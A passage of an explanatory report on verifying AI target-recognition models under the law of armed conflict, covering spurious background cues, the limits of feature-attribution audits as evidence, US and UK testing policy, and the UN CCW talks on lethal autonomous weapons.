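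A drone unit could collect that footage in days by running the model without adding its outputs to a target list. The unit has to repeat the test when snow falls or the front moves. It cannot run the test before the first strikes on a country whose airspace is closed to drones, although satellite images may work instead if the model uses them.

A second sensor helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first sensor's. In the same invented district, a model in unfamiliar scenery flagged 60 military and 490 civilian vehicles, so 11% of its flags were right. Suppose a heat sensor confirms 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly confirms 10% of the civilian ones. That leaves 54 military and 49 civilian vehicles, so 52% of the confirmed flags are right. If the heat sensor's software was trained on flights over the same woods and wrongly confirms half the civilian vehicles, while still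 confirming 90% of the military ones, only 18% are right. A second sensor that relies on the same shortcut as the first therefore provides very little corroboration. Adding a second sensor also requires another aircraft or pod, causes some delay, and means that some real targets are rejected.

Analysts who check the raw image help most if they judge it before they see the label and look for features the model may have ignored, such as a gun barrel or tracks. They can catch less in blurred images and radar images. These checks take staff time, and estimates of the pace of strikes in the war with Iran give an idea of how much. Gbele reports nearly 2,000 targets struck in the first four days, while Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports of about 5,000 in 96 hours. At the higher pace, spending 20 minutes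 on each target would occupy about 17 analysts at any moment, or some 50 in three shifts, which is plainly feasible for a large air force. At 1,000 targets an hour, which Woodcock and Dorsey report as a Pentagon ambition, the same check would occupy more than 330 analysts at any moment.

Limits on where and when a model may run take almost no effort to program. The military disadvantage is that enemy vehicles outside the permitted area escape, or crews must find them by other means. These limits are the only check on the list that offers some protection against an undiscovered shortcut, because they keep the model to conditions in which testers have measured its errors. They are also the check best suited to an autonomous weapon.

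Records take little storage. A five-megabyte image for each of 5,000 targets comes to 25 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Keeping the image, the score and the model version doesn't protect the vehicle under attack, so a lawyer could fairly say that it isn't verification. It fits better under the duty of constant care in Article 57(1), since it allows the army to find a fault before the next hundred strikes. Jamming may stop an autonomous weapon from sending back its last frame.

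### Testing for protected emblems

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, written after the Minab strike, proposes the narrower test of whether targeting software recognises the red cross, red crescent and red crystal. Military models learn mainly from combat footage, in which these emblems seem to be missing or treated as background. Software may also easily mistake aid workers for fighters, because they travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, use guarded compounds and talk regularly to armed groups. The article finds no specific Pentagon requirement that targeting software recognise the emblems.

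The article proposes pass-or-fail tests in which a system must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Before a system is deployed, the heads of US regional commands would have to certify that it had been validated for local aid groups and civilian conditions. The article also recommends that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose which targeting algorithms were involved in incidents of civilian harm.

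The emblem test is easy to run and worth having. An enemy might paint red crosses on ammunition trucks, as the article acknowledges, but the test governs only what the software recommends, and a commander who has evidence of the misuse could still act on it. The sensor is a bigger obstacle, because a painted cross does not show in an ordinary radar image.

A model could also pass the test by relying on the wrong feature. If every marked vehicle in the test is a white ambulance on a paved road, the model may have learned to recognize white paint or asphalt instead of the emblem, and it could flag a muddy ambulance in a field as a target. Testers would need to show it the same vehicle in the same place with and without the emblem. Even then, the test would not help protect the farmer, whose truck has no emblem.

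### What the United States and Britain require

The main American rule is still the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that its procedures are meant to ensure that weapons function as intended, operate within geographic limits, allow for termination and withstand enemy manipulation. The directive also calls for new testing when machine learning changes how a system operates. It does not mention background cues, and because it governs weapons, a system such as Maven that only recommends targets appears to fall largely outside it.

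The update that the White House ordered in June 2026, in the presidential memorandum NSPM-11, was due in early September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published it by early December. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum also requires a review every year after the update. The memorandum orders standard testing methods for high-security AI systems, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), but its aims also include "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (quoted in Gallego).

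The Pentagon's practice lags behind its written rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that 29 of the 64 steps in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts for this work by February. An earlier GAO analysis found that department-wide test policies were not fully consistent with the practice of testing early and repeatedly (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025). This is the weakness that matters most for a retrained model.

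Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it as treaty law. Its main policy on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which requires AI to comply with national and international law and with principles that include reliability and the mitigation of bias and harm. It tells users to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", as quoted by CSIS. That is more than a one-time review, but a unit that moved its model from a desert to a forest would have to decide for itself what rate was appropriate. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, criticise the ministry for publishing detailed ethical guidance but remarkably little on the law.

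### Would these demands push armies back to worse methods?

Soldiers understandably object that people misidentify targets too, as the crew that attacked the Kunduz hospital did. They argue that if lawyers require many tests of the software but none of a tired observer with binoculars, commanders will use the observer, and more civilians may die. Wolf accepts part of this objection, writing that there is no intrinsic reason for software to make more false identifications than people do.

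An army that claims its model is more accurate than an observer in a particular valley needs evidence of the model's error rate there, which a local test provides. Without the test, it can't rely on the comparison. An army that ran the test and got a good result has already done most of the checking that opponents call impractical. Their objection is stronger against demands for perfection, or for a full new review after every small software update.

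The number of strikes matters as well. Suppose observers produce 100 targets a week, 10% of them civilian, while the software produces 1,000, 5% of them civilian. The software has half the error rate, but if every target is struck, it leads to 50 strikes on civilians a week instead of 10. The law judges each attack separately, so the higher total doesn't make the software unlawful, but it does weaken the argument that better accuracy alone protects civilians.

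Wolf reports a different position from Israel's armed forces, which say that people verify the targets a system proposes just as they would without it. If so, a shortcut in the model would do little more than waste analysts' time. This argument depends on the human check being independent of the system's label and keeping up with the longer list of targets.

Woodcock and Dorsey fear that armies will come to judge what is "feasible" by the speed of the machines, so that checking a target for 20 minutes becomes unreasonable because the software produces a new one every few seconds. The text of Article 57 does not rule this out, since feasibility depends on the circumstances of the time. But unlike a gun crew under fire, a headquarters attacking buildings that would still be there the next day chose its own pace. It could have slowed down, so that pace should count for little as a reason for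 not checking.

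## Can a feature-attribution audit show that an attack had lawful grounds?

Feature-attribution software scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. A government defending a strike could show the court the drone's frame with the vehicle coloured red and the trees behind it blue, and an expert could explain that red marks the parts of the image that raised the score for "tank". The picture's value as evidence depends on how the software calculated the colours and on what the government wants to prove with it, even though red on the vehicle seems to remove the worry about spurious features.

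### How the methods divide the credit

The simplest method measures how much the model's score for a label would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. If S is the score and x is the image, the resulting map is the gradient ∂S/∂x, which software can calculate for every pixel at once.

A gradient measures the effect of only small changes, so it can be close to zero for the cue that produced the label. The invented model described earlier adds 3.5 to its total for trees and 1 for a turret, and it gives a tank beside trees a score of 0.97. The gradient there is only 0.10 for the trees and 0.03 for the turret, because small changes barely move a score so close to its maximum. Without the trees, the score would fall to 0.50.

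Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image x̄ that stands for "nothing there", often a black one, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula, which for pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. In the invented model, adding trees and a turret to an image with neither raises the score from 0.269 to 0.971. Integrated gradients attributes 0.546 of that rise to the trees and 0.156 to the turret. The attributions always add up to the whole rise, a property called completeness.

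Grad-CAM works on a later stage of the calculation. The last layers of a convolutional network hold many small grids, each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurred. Grad-CAM gives grid k a weight equal to the average gradient of the label's score y over the grid's G × G cells, then adds up the weighted grids and drops negative values:

w_k = (1/G²) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂A^k_ij

map = max(0, Σ_k w_k A^k)

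The resulting heatmap is coarse. ResNet-50, a common network, shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 32, so a 128-by-128-pixel radar image becomes a four-by-four grid. One red cell can easily cover part of a vehicle and a good deal of the grass beside it.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the players are parts of the image. The value of part i is its average contribution over every order in which the parts could be added:

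φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n parts, S is a group of parts that leaves out part i, and v(S) is the model's score when filler replaces every part not in S.

Suppose there are two parts, the vehicle and the background, and the score for "tank" is 0.10 with neither, 0.60 with the vehicle alone, 0.50 with the background alone and 0.90 with both. Adding the vehicle raises the score by 0.50 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.45. Adding the background raises the score by 0.40 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its value is 0.35. The two values add up to the total gain of 0.80.

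An expert could truthfully report that the vehicle contributed more than the background. But very different models can have the same Shapley values:

| Invented scores for "tank" | Neither | Vehicle alone | Background alone | Both | Vehicle's value | Background's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
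| Model C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Model B returns a high score only when both the vehicle and the background are present. Model C gives 0.80 to an empty clearing. If the software lists everything above 0.75, Model C will put empty ground on a target list, and the Shapley values alone would not reveal this. The interaction between the two parts does distinguish the models. It is the score with both parts, minus the two scores with each part alone, plus the score with neither. The interaction is −0.10 for Model A, 0.70 for Model B and −0.70 for Model C, where a negative figure means that the two parts largely duplicate each other.

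### What audits of radar models have found

Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network that classified 97.6% of MSTAR's military vehicles correctly. As Shaya recounts, they concluded that the network relied on clutter for 6 of the 10 vehicle types. Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022) also used Grad-CAM on MSTAR and found the opposite, that clutter "plays no role". They supported this with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image, and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values.

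Both findings could be true, since the two teams studied different networks, and training can lead one network to rely on the grass and another on the hull. But a judge would have two expert reports that applied the same method to the same dataset and reached opposite conclusions. The masking experiments described earlier make the Fraunhofer result hard to accept as a general claim about the benchmark.

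Li and colleagues divided each MSTAR image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, then used Shapley values to measure how much each region contributed in eight networks. Clutter's share of the total contribution ranged from 27% to 50%, and it exceeded the vehicle's share in four of the networks. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also had the highest clutter share, at 50%, compared with 27% for the vehicle.

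In one small network, clutter's share rose early in training, before the network had learned to use the vehicles well. For the four vehicle types that were dimmest relative to their surroundings, the vehicle's contribution to that network's correct answers was negative, meaning that replacing the vehicle with filler made the network more confident that the vehicle was there.

Li and colleagues filled each missing region with faint random noise, because a black patch would look like a radar shadow. They report that the total score varies with the filler, the network and the vehicle type, so they published shares instead of raw values. Their vehicle outlines came from computer models and did not always match the radar image. The 27% and 50% figures are therefore good evidence that networks differ and that clutter matters, but a different filler would have changed them.

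In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, compared the methods more broadly. They applied nine attribution methods to six networks trained on simulated radar images of military vehicles and tested on real images. Most maps were brightest on or near the vehicle, which is mildly reassuring, but the maps varied so much that the researchers could not name a best method. They also scored each map for faithfulness, meaning how well it predicts which changes to the image will change the output. One method seemed to produce faithful maps for only two of the six networks, while another seemed to do so for all six.

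Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's credit by (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. If the baseline is black, a black pixel therefore receives no credit, whatever the network does with it. In radar images the shadow behind a vehicle is black or nearly so. Heiligers and Huizing found that a network could correctly classify 77.0% of MSTAR images from the shadow alone, so an attribution map with a black baseline can leave out a very informative region.

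### Do the maps describe the model at all?

In 2018 the interpretability researcher Julius Adebayo and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed a simple test of feature-attribution maps. They replaced a trained network's learned settings with random ones, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. If a map describes what the network has learned, it should degrade as the settings are replaced.

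The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but two popular variants, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced practically the same maps for the ruined network as for the trained one. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative credits became scrambled almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the test picture remained visible because the method multiplies by the image. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model, and found a strong resemblance.

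They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and some of the maps for these networks still looked sensible. An analyst judging only by eye could have mistaken them for genuine explanations.

Later work was less critical of some methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's outcome depends on the task and the images, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the tests to detection models, which draw boxes around objects and are closer to what a drone uses. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the model, but not that the map would expose a spurious feature.

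Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal that a classifier relies on a spurious cue. They built defective classifiers by adding a cue to the training pictures of one class: a hospital's tag on X-rays, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into that class.

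The maps highlighted the tag when the tester knew about it and examined pictures that contained it, but they gave no clear sign of a problem when the tester had only ordinary pictures. They also produced false positives, often highlighting the tag in models that ignored it. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, which has no distinct object for a map to highlight. The brightness and texture of grass in a radar image seem more like the blur than the tag.

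Their experiment with 200 people is more worrying for anyone who hopes to give analysts attribution maps. Participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a defective classifier, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with a gradient-based map, even when the researchers had told participants about possible spurious cues. The median fell below the midpoint, to 2, only among participants who had received this warning and used a method that tests for a named concept, such as stripes.

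*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a milder conclusion, that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious cues, and proposed a way to score very different methods on one scale. The experiments therefore do not rule out that maps can help, but they show that a map with no visible spurious cue is weak evidence of a sound model when nobody knew which cue to look for.

### The impossibility results

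The experiments left open whether a better method might fix the problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on all attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, the credit each feature gets depends only on its own effect.

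An auditor wants a rule that uses the credit assigned to a feature to decide whether the model is sensitive to that feature. Such a rule can be judged by the rate at which it catches models that are sensitive and the rate at which it clears models that are not. The theorem states that, in the worst case over any reasonably rich class of models, these two rates add up to no more than 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves, with 0.5 for each.

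Integrated gradients and SHAP mix the model's behaviour near the real image with its behaviour at a baseline that may be far away. The proof therefore keeps the model's behaviour near the image unchanged and alters it elsewhere to give a feature any chosen credit. As a result, a feature may get zero credit when it matters a great deal, or high credit when it doesn't matter at all.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the worst case arises in networks that weren't built to fool auditors, by training ordinary networks on eight standard datasets. On the three image datasets, every method they tried, including plain gradients, did about as well as guessing at finding which pixels the output was sensitive to. On simple tables of numbers, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. The images were small and the tests treated single pixels as features, whereas a lawyer cares about whole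 regions such as a treeline, but the theorem extends to groups of features.

They also propose testing the model directly instead of summarising it, by changing a feature many times and recording what the model returns, to find out whether the output depends on that feature. They calculate that, if there is a limit on how sharply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a small radar image, that is a modest amount of computing.

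### What work since 2025 has changed

Newer research has mostly strengthened the earlier doubts. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are correlated. Faithful means that the ranking agrees with the model, stable means that it stays the same for other models that perform equally well, and complete means that it ranks every feature against every other. If two equally good models rely on different features, a single ranking must be wrong about one of the models unless it leaves the order of those features open.

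If trees and tanks appear together in the training photographs, a contractor who trains the same network on them twice may get one version that relies on turrets and another that relies on trees, with the same test score. An audit of the version the army bought in March therefore does not show which features its June replacement relies on.

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) compared five attribution methods on three datasets of satellite and aerial images, using ten measures of quality. The results of methods that cover parts of the image depended heavily on what replaced the covered parts. Grad-CAM worked less well when an image contained several labelled things, as battlefield images normally do. The quality measures were also flawed, and those that check an attribution map by covering parts of the image depended on the replacement in the same way.

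Researchers can end up choosing an attribution method because its maps look right. For example, in *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images* (December 2025), Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to recognise three kinds of ship and aircraft in satellite radar images. Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the background, which they attributed to the peculiarities of radar. They prefer their own method because its maps cover the target almost entirely.

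The network may instead have used the background, since ships are mostly on water and aircraft on tarmac, in which case Grad-CAM was right. The new method also multiplies its map by the radar image, much as integrated gradients does. Ships and aircraft are bright in radar images, so the map would tend to highlight them whatever the network relied on. Sun and colleagues report no masking test that would settle whether the network used the background.

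Vision-language models, which connect images with text, are newer still in this field. Shaya found that two of them, used without further training, were much worse at recognising MSTAR vehicles than networks trained for the job. Nobody appears to have published an attribution audit of such a model on military vehicles. These models can also write a reason for their answer, such as "tank, because of the visible turret". That reason is another output of the model, and it would need the same testing as the label before anyone could treat it as an explanation of what produced the label.

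### Three claims that an audit might support

An expert who shows a court a red vehicle may be understood to prove any of three things:

- the model relies on vehicles in general
- the model relied on the vehicle in this frame
- the commander had grounds to believe that the target was military

A single attribution map cannot show that a network generally relies on the vehicle, because it explains only one output. Bauer and colleagues suggest calculating maps for many images and measuring how much of the attribution falls inside the vehicle's outline. By that measure, one of their networks relied clearly more on the vehicle than on its shadow, while a smaller one showed less difference between the two. An audit would have to use images from the terrain where the army uses the model and average the results separately for each vehicle type, because a network's reliance on the ground can differ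 between types.

Attribution comes closest to the second claim. An expert who has the frame and the right version of the model can calculate a map for the output that led to the strike. But the question of what the model "relied on" may have no single answer. In Model C above, the vehicle alone is enough for a score of 0.90 and the background alone for 0.80, so removing either leaves the vehicle on the target list. One can say that the model relied on both or that it needed neither. The Shapley values are 0.45 for the vehicle and 0.35 for the background, based on a rule of fair division. That rule is sensible for sharing winnings, but it was not designed to determine whether a model would have mistaken a farm truck for a tank.

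The third claim is about a person, but the map describes only the model's calculation. Suppose the model labels an excavator as a tank because of its tracks and long arm. The map will accurately show that the model relied on the excavator, but the target will still be civilian. Bauer and colleagues note a related problem in earlier research, that images a model labels wrongly can produce much the same maps as images it labels correctly. Conversely, the map may highlight the treeline when the commander has an hour of footage of the same vehicle firing its gun. In that case the strike had excellent grounds, and what the model relied on hardly matters.

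An audit can still support the third claim indirectly, by giving a commander some reason to think that test results from another region carry over. An army that tested its model in Poland and uses it in Romania would have a better argument if a sound audit showed that the ground contributed little to the model's output. The army would also need an error rate for civilian vehicles and some knowledge of how common military vehicles are in the area. An audit consisting of a few attractive pictures would be weak evidence.

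### Before the strike and after it

A gradient map or a Grad-CAM map takes little more computing than the label itself, so the software can show one on the analyst's screen. The map then becomes part of the information available at the time, which is the legal basis for judging whether the attack was reasonable.

If the attribution map highlights the trees, the analyst has a reason to look again, and an officer who ignored it would find it harder to call the mistake reasonable. A map that highlights the vehicle adds much less than it seems to, because it comes from the same model and the same frame as the label and so is not a second source. The repeated calls to one informant at Kunduz had the same weakness. The ratings in the dog-breed study suggest that people would rarely reject a defective model because of its attribution map, and false alarms would lead analysts to ignore the maps that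 mattered.

An attribution map that an expert makes a year after a strike can be as good evidence about the model as one made at the time, because most of these methods return the same map whenever someone runs them with the same frame, settings and version. But the later map is almost no evidence about the commander. Nobody had it when the commander decided, so even a favorable map cannot supply grounds that were missing on the day of the strike.

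An attribution map made after the attack can hurt a state more than help it. If the map highlights the treeline, and further tests confirm that the model used it, the state has to explain why nobody ran those tests before fielding the model. That is harder to explain if the tests were inexpensive.

If nobody kept the image that the model processed before the strike, experts may try to reconstruct the scene from other pictures. An attribution map made from that reconstruction would describe the model's response to a different image, so a court should give it little weight.

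### Maps chosen to persuade

Most research on attribution assumes that everyone involved wants to know the truth about the model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) examines cases where the party supplying the explanation has something to lose. Its example is a bank that has refused someone a loan. The bank builds the model, runs the explanation software and gives the result to the customer, who may use it against the bank.

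Without lying, a bank in that position can choose the attribution method, its settings, and the reference data used as a baseline. It can even train the model so that its explanations come out well. Bordt and colleagues ran four methods on the same prediction about the same person. One gave great weight to the first item in the person's record, while another gave the most weight to the ninth. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no unique "true reason" that could show which of the four was right.

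A government defending a strike is in the same position as the bank but has more freedom, because the bank's record had twelve named items, whereas an image has thousands of pixels and no agreed way to group them. The nine methods from the Sandia study would give an expert nine maps of one frame, even without changing the baseline. An expert working for the victims could also look for a method that marks the trees in red. People tend to judge a map by whether it looks sensible, so the side with the tidier map has an unfair advantage.

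Rules about procedure would remove some of this freedom. An army could fix the method, the filler and the settings in writing when it fields the model, before there is any strike to defend. It could also keep every map its experts produce, including those they decide not to show. Bordt and colleagues doubt that rules are enough. They conclude that explanations of this kind are unsuitable where interests conflict, and that an examiner with access to the model would do better to test its decisions directly. If society is unwilling to leave the owner any discretion, they write, the only solution is to forbid such models and use interpretable ones. Their argument concerns loans, jobs and university places under European law, and nobody appears to have applied it to the law of war, where the conflict of interest after a lethal strike is at least as sharp.

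### Who could demand the records

To check an audit, an outsider needs the frame, the model, the software's threshold, and the settings of the attribution method. A description of the training pictures would also help, because it might show which cues appeared with which labels.

The armed forces' own investigators are best placed to get all this, since they can order a unit to hand over its files. But a contractor may hold the model, and its contract may not require it to keep old versions. National prosecutors are the next best placed, and can obtain recordings and images when the state cooperates, as they did in the Kunduz inquiry. Legislators can ask, but the Pentagon has not released the Minab findings that members of Congress demanded.

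International courts depend more on the state's cooperation. The Rome Statute lets a member state refuse to hand over evidence that concerns its national security, after trying to agree on a way to protect it. The European Court of Human Rights can draw an inference from a government's silence, as it did over MH17. Families usually have the least access and are the most likely to receive an attribution image instead of the model itself.

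The secrecy is sometimes justified, because an audit that works would reveal what makes the model return "tank". An enemy who learned that the gun barrel mattered most could cover the barrel, and one who learned that the treeline mattered could park in the open. A state could meet this concern by letting an expert with security clearance run a test that both sides had agreed on and report only the results. A numerical result suits this arrangement well. For example, reporting that the model returned "tank" in 41 of 50 versions of a frame with the vehicle removed would disclose the fault, but not the frame itself or the model's design.

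### How a masking test compares

A masking test is closely related to attribution, since Shapley values and other occlusion methods also cover up regions and measure the change. But a masking test gives the model's outputs themselves, while attribution converts them into credit and loses some of the information. For example, a judge given the four scores for each model in the table could immediately tell Models A, B and C apart.

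Masking can itself cause errors, since the black patch is unfamiliar to the model. An expert can reduce this problem by using several kinds of filler or by placing the vehicle against real backgrounds from the same area. The expert also has to run the deployed model, because a new network trained on masked images, as in Shaya's experiments, would not show what the deployed model did with a particular frame. Masking also tests only features that someone already suspects, such as the trees.

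Attribution can help engineers debug their own model by pointing to a region that nobody had considered. If a map repeatedly highlights one corner of the frame, an engineer has good reason to investigate that corner, even if the method is unreliable. Bordt and colleagues' objection does not apply here, because these engineers have no motive to pick a flattering map.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
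|---|---|---|
| Gradient map or Grad-CAM map | Where a cue might be | May look right when the model is wrong |
| Shapley values for regions | How the credit for a score divides | Different models can have the same values |
| Masking test on the saved frame | What the model returns without the vehicle | Depends on the filler |
| Civilian truck placed in the same scene | Whether the model would have flagged a farmer there | Needs realistic images |

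A lawyer should want the last test in the table most, because it concerns the people whom the duty to verify protects. It also makes conflicts between experts easier to resolve. In a case about Model C, the government's expert could truthfully testify that the vehicle contributed more to the score than the trees did, and the victims' expert could truthfully testify that the model gave 0.80 to the same clearing when it was empty. The court need not decide which expert understands the mathematics better, because only the second statement describes what would have happened to a farmer who parked there.

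## What positions have states taken at the UN weapons talks?

The case for testing a model on local ground and limiting where it runs comes from lawyers' readings of a 1977 treaty that does not mention software. States could settle the matter by agreeing on rules for autonomous weapons, which they have discussed in Geneva since 2014. In September 2026 their experts adopted a list of possible elements for such rules, but in November the states could not agree to turn the list into a treaty.

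### How the talks work

The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. In 2013 its parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They met informally in each of the next three years and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group consists of government delegations, and observers such as the ICRC may speak but cannot block a decision.

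The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. This also encourages wording that each side can interpret in its own way.

In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles, which affirm that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. They also call for legal reviews of new weapons and for risk assessment during design, testing and deployment. The principles are not binding, and they do not cover error rates or training data. In 2023 the experts went a little further, saying that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*).

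Later that year the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks, so delegates called it the rolling text.

### What the rolling text contains

The table gives the wording of the GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025), in the version of 18 December 2025, on the points that matter most for a target-recognition model. LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.

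| Subject | December 2025 draft | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Nobody may make civilians or civilian objects "the object of an attack by LAWS" | Prohibition |
| Foreseeable effects | No use if the effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires | Prohibition |
| Human judgement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" | Stated as a need; states "should" take the listed measures |
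| Testing | Includes "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments" | "Should" |
| Data | Prevent and mitigate "unintended bias, including bias in data sets", as much as possible | "Should" |
| Reliability, predictability, explainability | No clause | None |

The listed measures for human control include limits on the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. A cap on the number of attacks would limit the harm from an undetected spurious feature, because a weapon allowed only three strikes cannot hit many farm trucks, however many the model mislabels. By the last session the chair's draft no longer mentioned the number of attacks, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it to be restored.

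The gap in the table's last row was later filled. According to the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, some participants at a January 2026 consultation pointed out that earlier agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. By July the draft included that language again, and it also covered explainability. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft as requiring that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable". It also called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments".

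These requirements were among the most disputed. On 3 September, the day before the session was due to end, In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed concepts in IHL. He kept the terms and added an explanation of what each required. Because a state can hardly guarantee that people understand a weapon, he also weakened one duty to require only that its use and effects *can* be understood. The exchange appears in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

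The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after the chair "stopped the clock" to let the meeting overrun. Delegations negotiated until the end, so the final wording may differ from the July draft. In his summary a week later, In den Bosch highlighted the requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

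### Would any clause cover a spurious feature?

None of these clauses mentions spurious features or image backgrounds, though several could apply to a model that relies on them.

The clause on data bias seems to be the most relevant to spurious features. Diplomats concerned about bias are mostly thinking of software that treats people differently because of ethnicity or sex, but to an engineer, a set of photographs in which every tank is next to woodland is also biased. The clause calls for states to mitigate bias "as much as possible" but does not explain how to find it, and ordinary testing would miss the kind in the tank photographs.

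The July draft's testing clause is more useful, mainly because of the word "variable". A laboratory that took the word seriously would photograph the same vehicles on several kinds of ground. But the clause, as the ICRC describes it, does not specify how many environments are enough.

The ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects has the most legal force, and its reach depends on what counts as an effect. Suppose a commander allows a weapon to strike up to three tanks in a ten-kilometre square over one hour. On a narrow reading, the commander has anticipated and limited the effects, since there will be at most three explosions in a known area. On a wider reading, a commander who does not know that the model responds to trees cannot anticipate whether those explosions will destroy tanks or farm trucks. The ICRC supports something close to the wider reading. It argues that this ban, together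 with the requirements of predictability and reliability, implements the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks. The wider reading is better, because a commander who knows where a blast will fall but has no idea what will be there can say little about whether the attack will distinguish military targets from civilian ones.

A weapon that always attacks vehicles beside trees is predictable to someone who knows about the trees, but it would also attack civilian vehicles there. The predictability requirement therefore protects civilians only if it means that the user can predict how often the weapon will strike a civilian vehicle in the place where it will operate. The word "adequately" does not specify an acceptable rate.

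Explainability is the weakest of the new requirements for this purpose, because a government could try to satisfy it with a heatmap that highlights the vehicle, and such maps often look sensible even when the model is faulty. The delegations that objected to the term had a point, since engineers haven't agreed on what counts as an explanation of a neural network either.

Under the December draft, states should also review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets. That would cover retraining but not using the weapon in a new area.

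### Do models that only advise a human fall within the text?

The December draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. It therefore does not cover software that only proposes targets to an analyst, such as Project Maven in its ordinary use or any decision-support system behind a strike like the one at Minab. The draft's clause on automation bias covers only the people who use autonomous weapons, although an analyst with a long target list is at least as exposed to that bias.

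An earlier draft of the rolling text, from July 2024, went slightly further. It covered weapons that need only nominal human input once activated, and excluded autonomous systems that are not weapons. The campaign organisation Article 36 (2024) welcomed the wording on nominal input as a way to close loopholes. The December 2025 version has no such wording, so a state could argue that an operator who approves each strike in two seconds has intervened.

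The chair partly answered that argument on the last day. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, he recorded the understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever it was designed for. Anduril's Altius drone would then seem to be covered even if an operator always makes the final decision.

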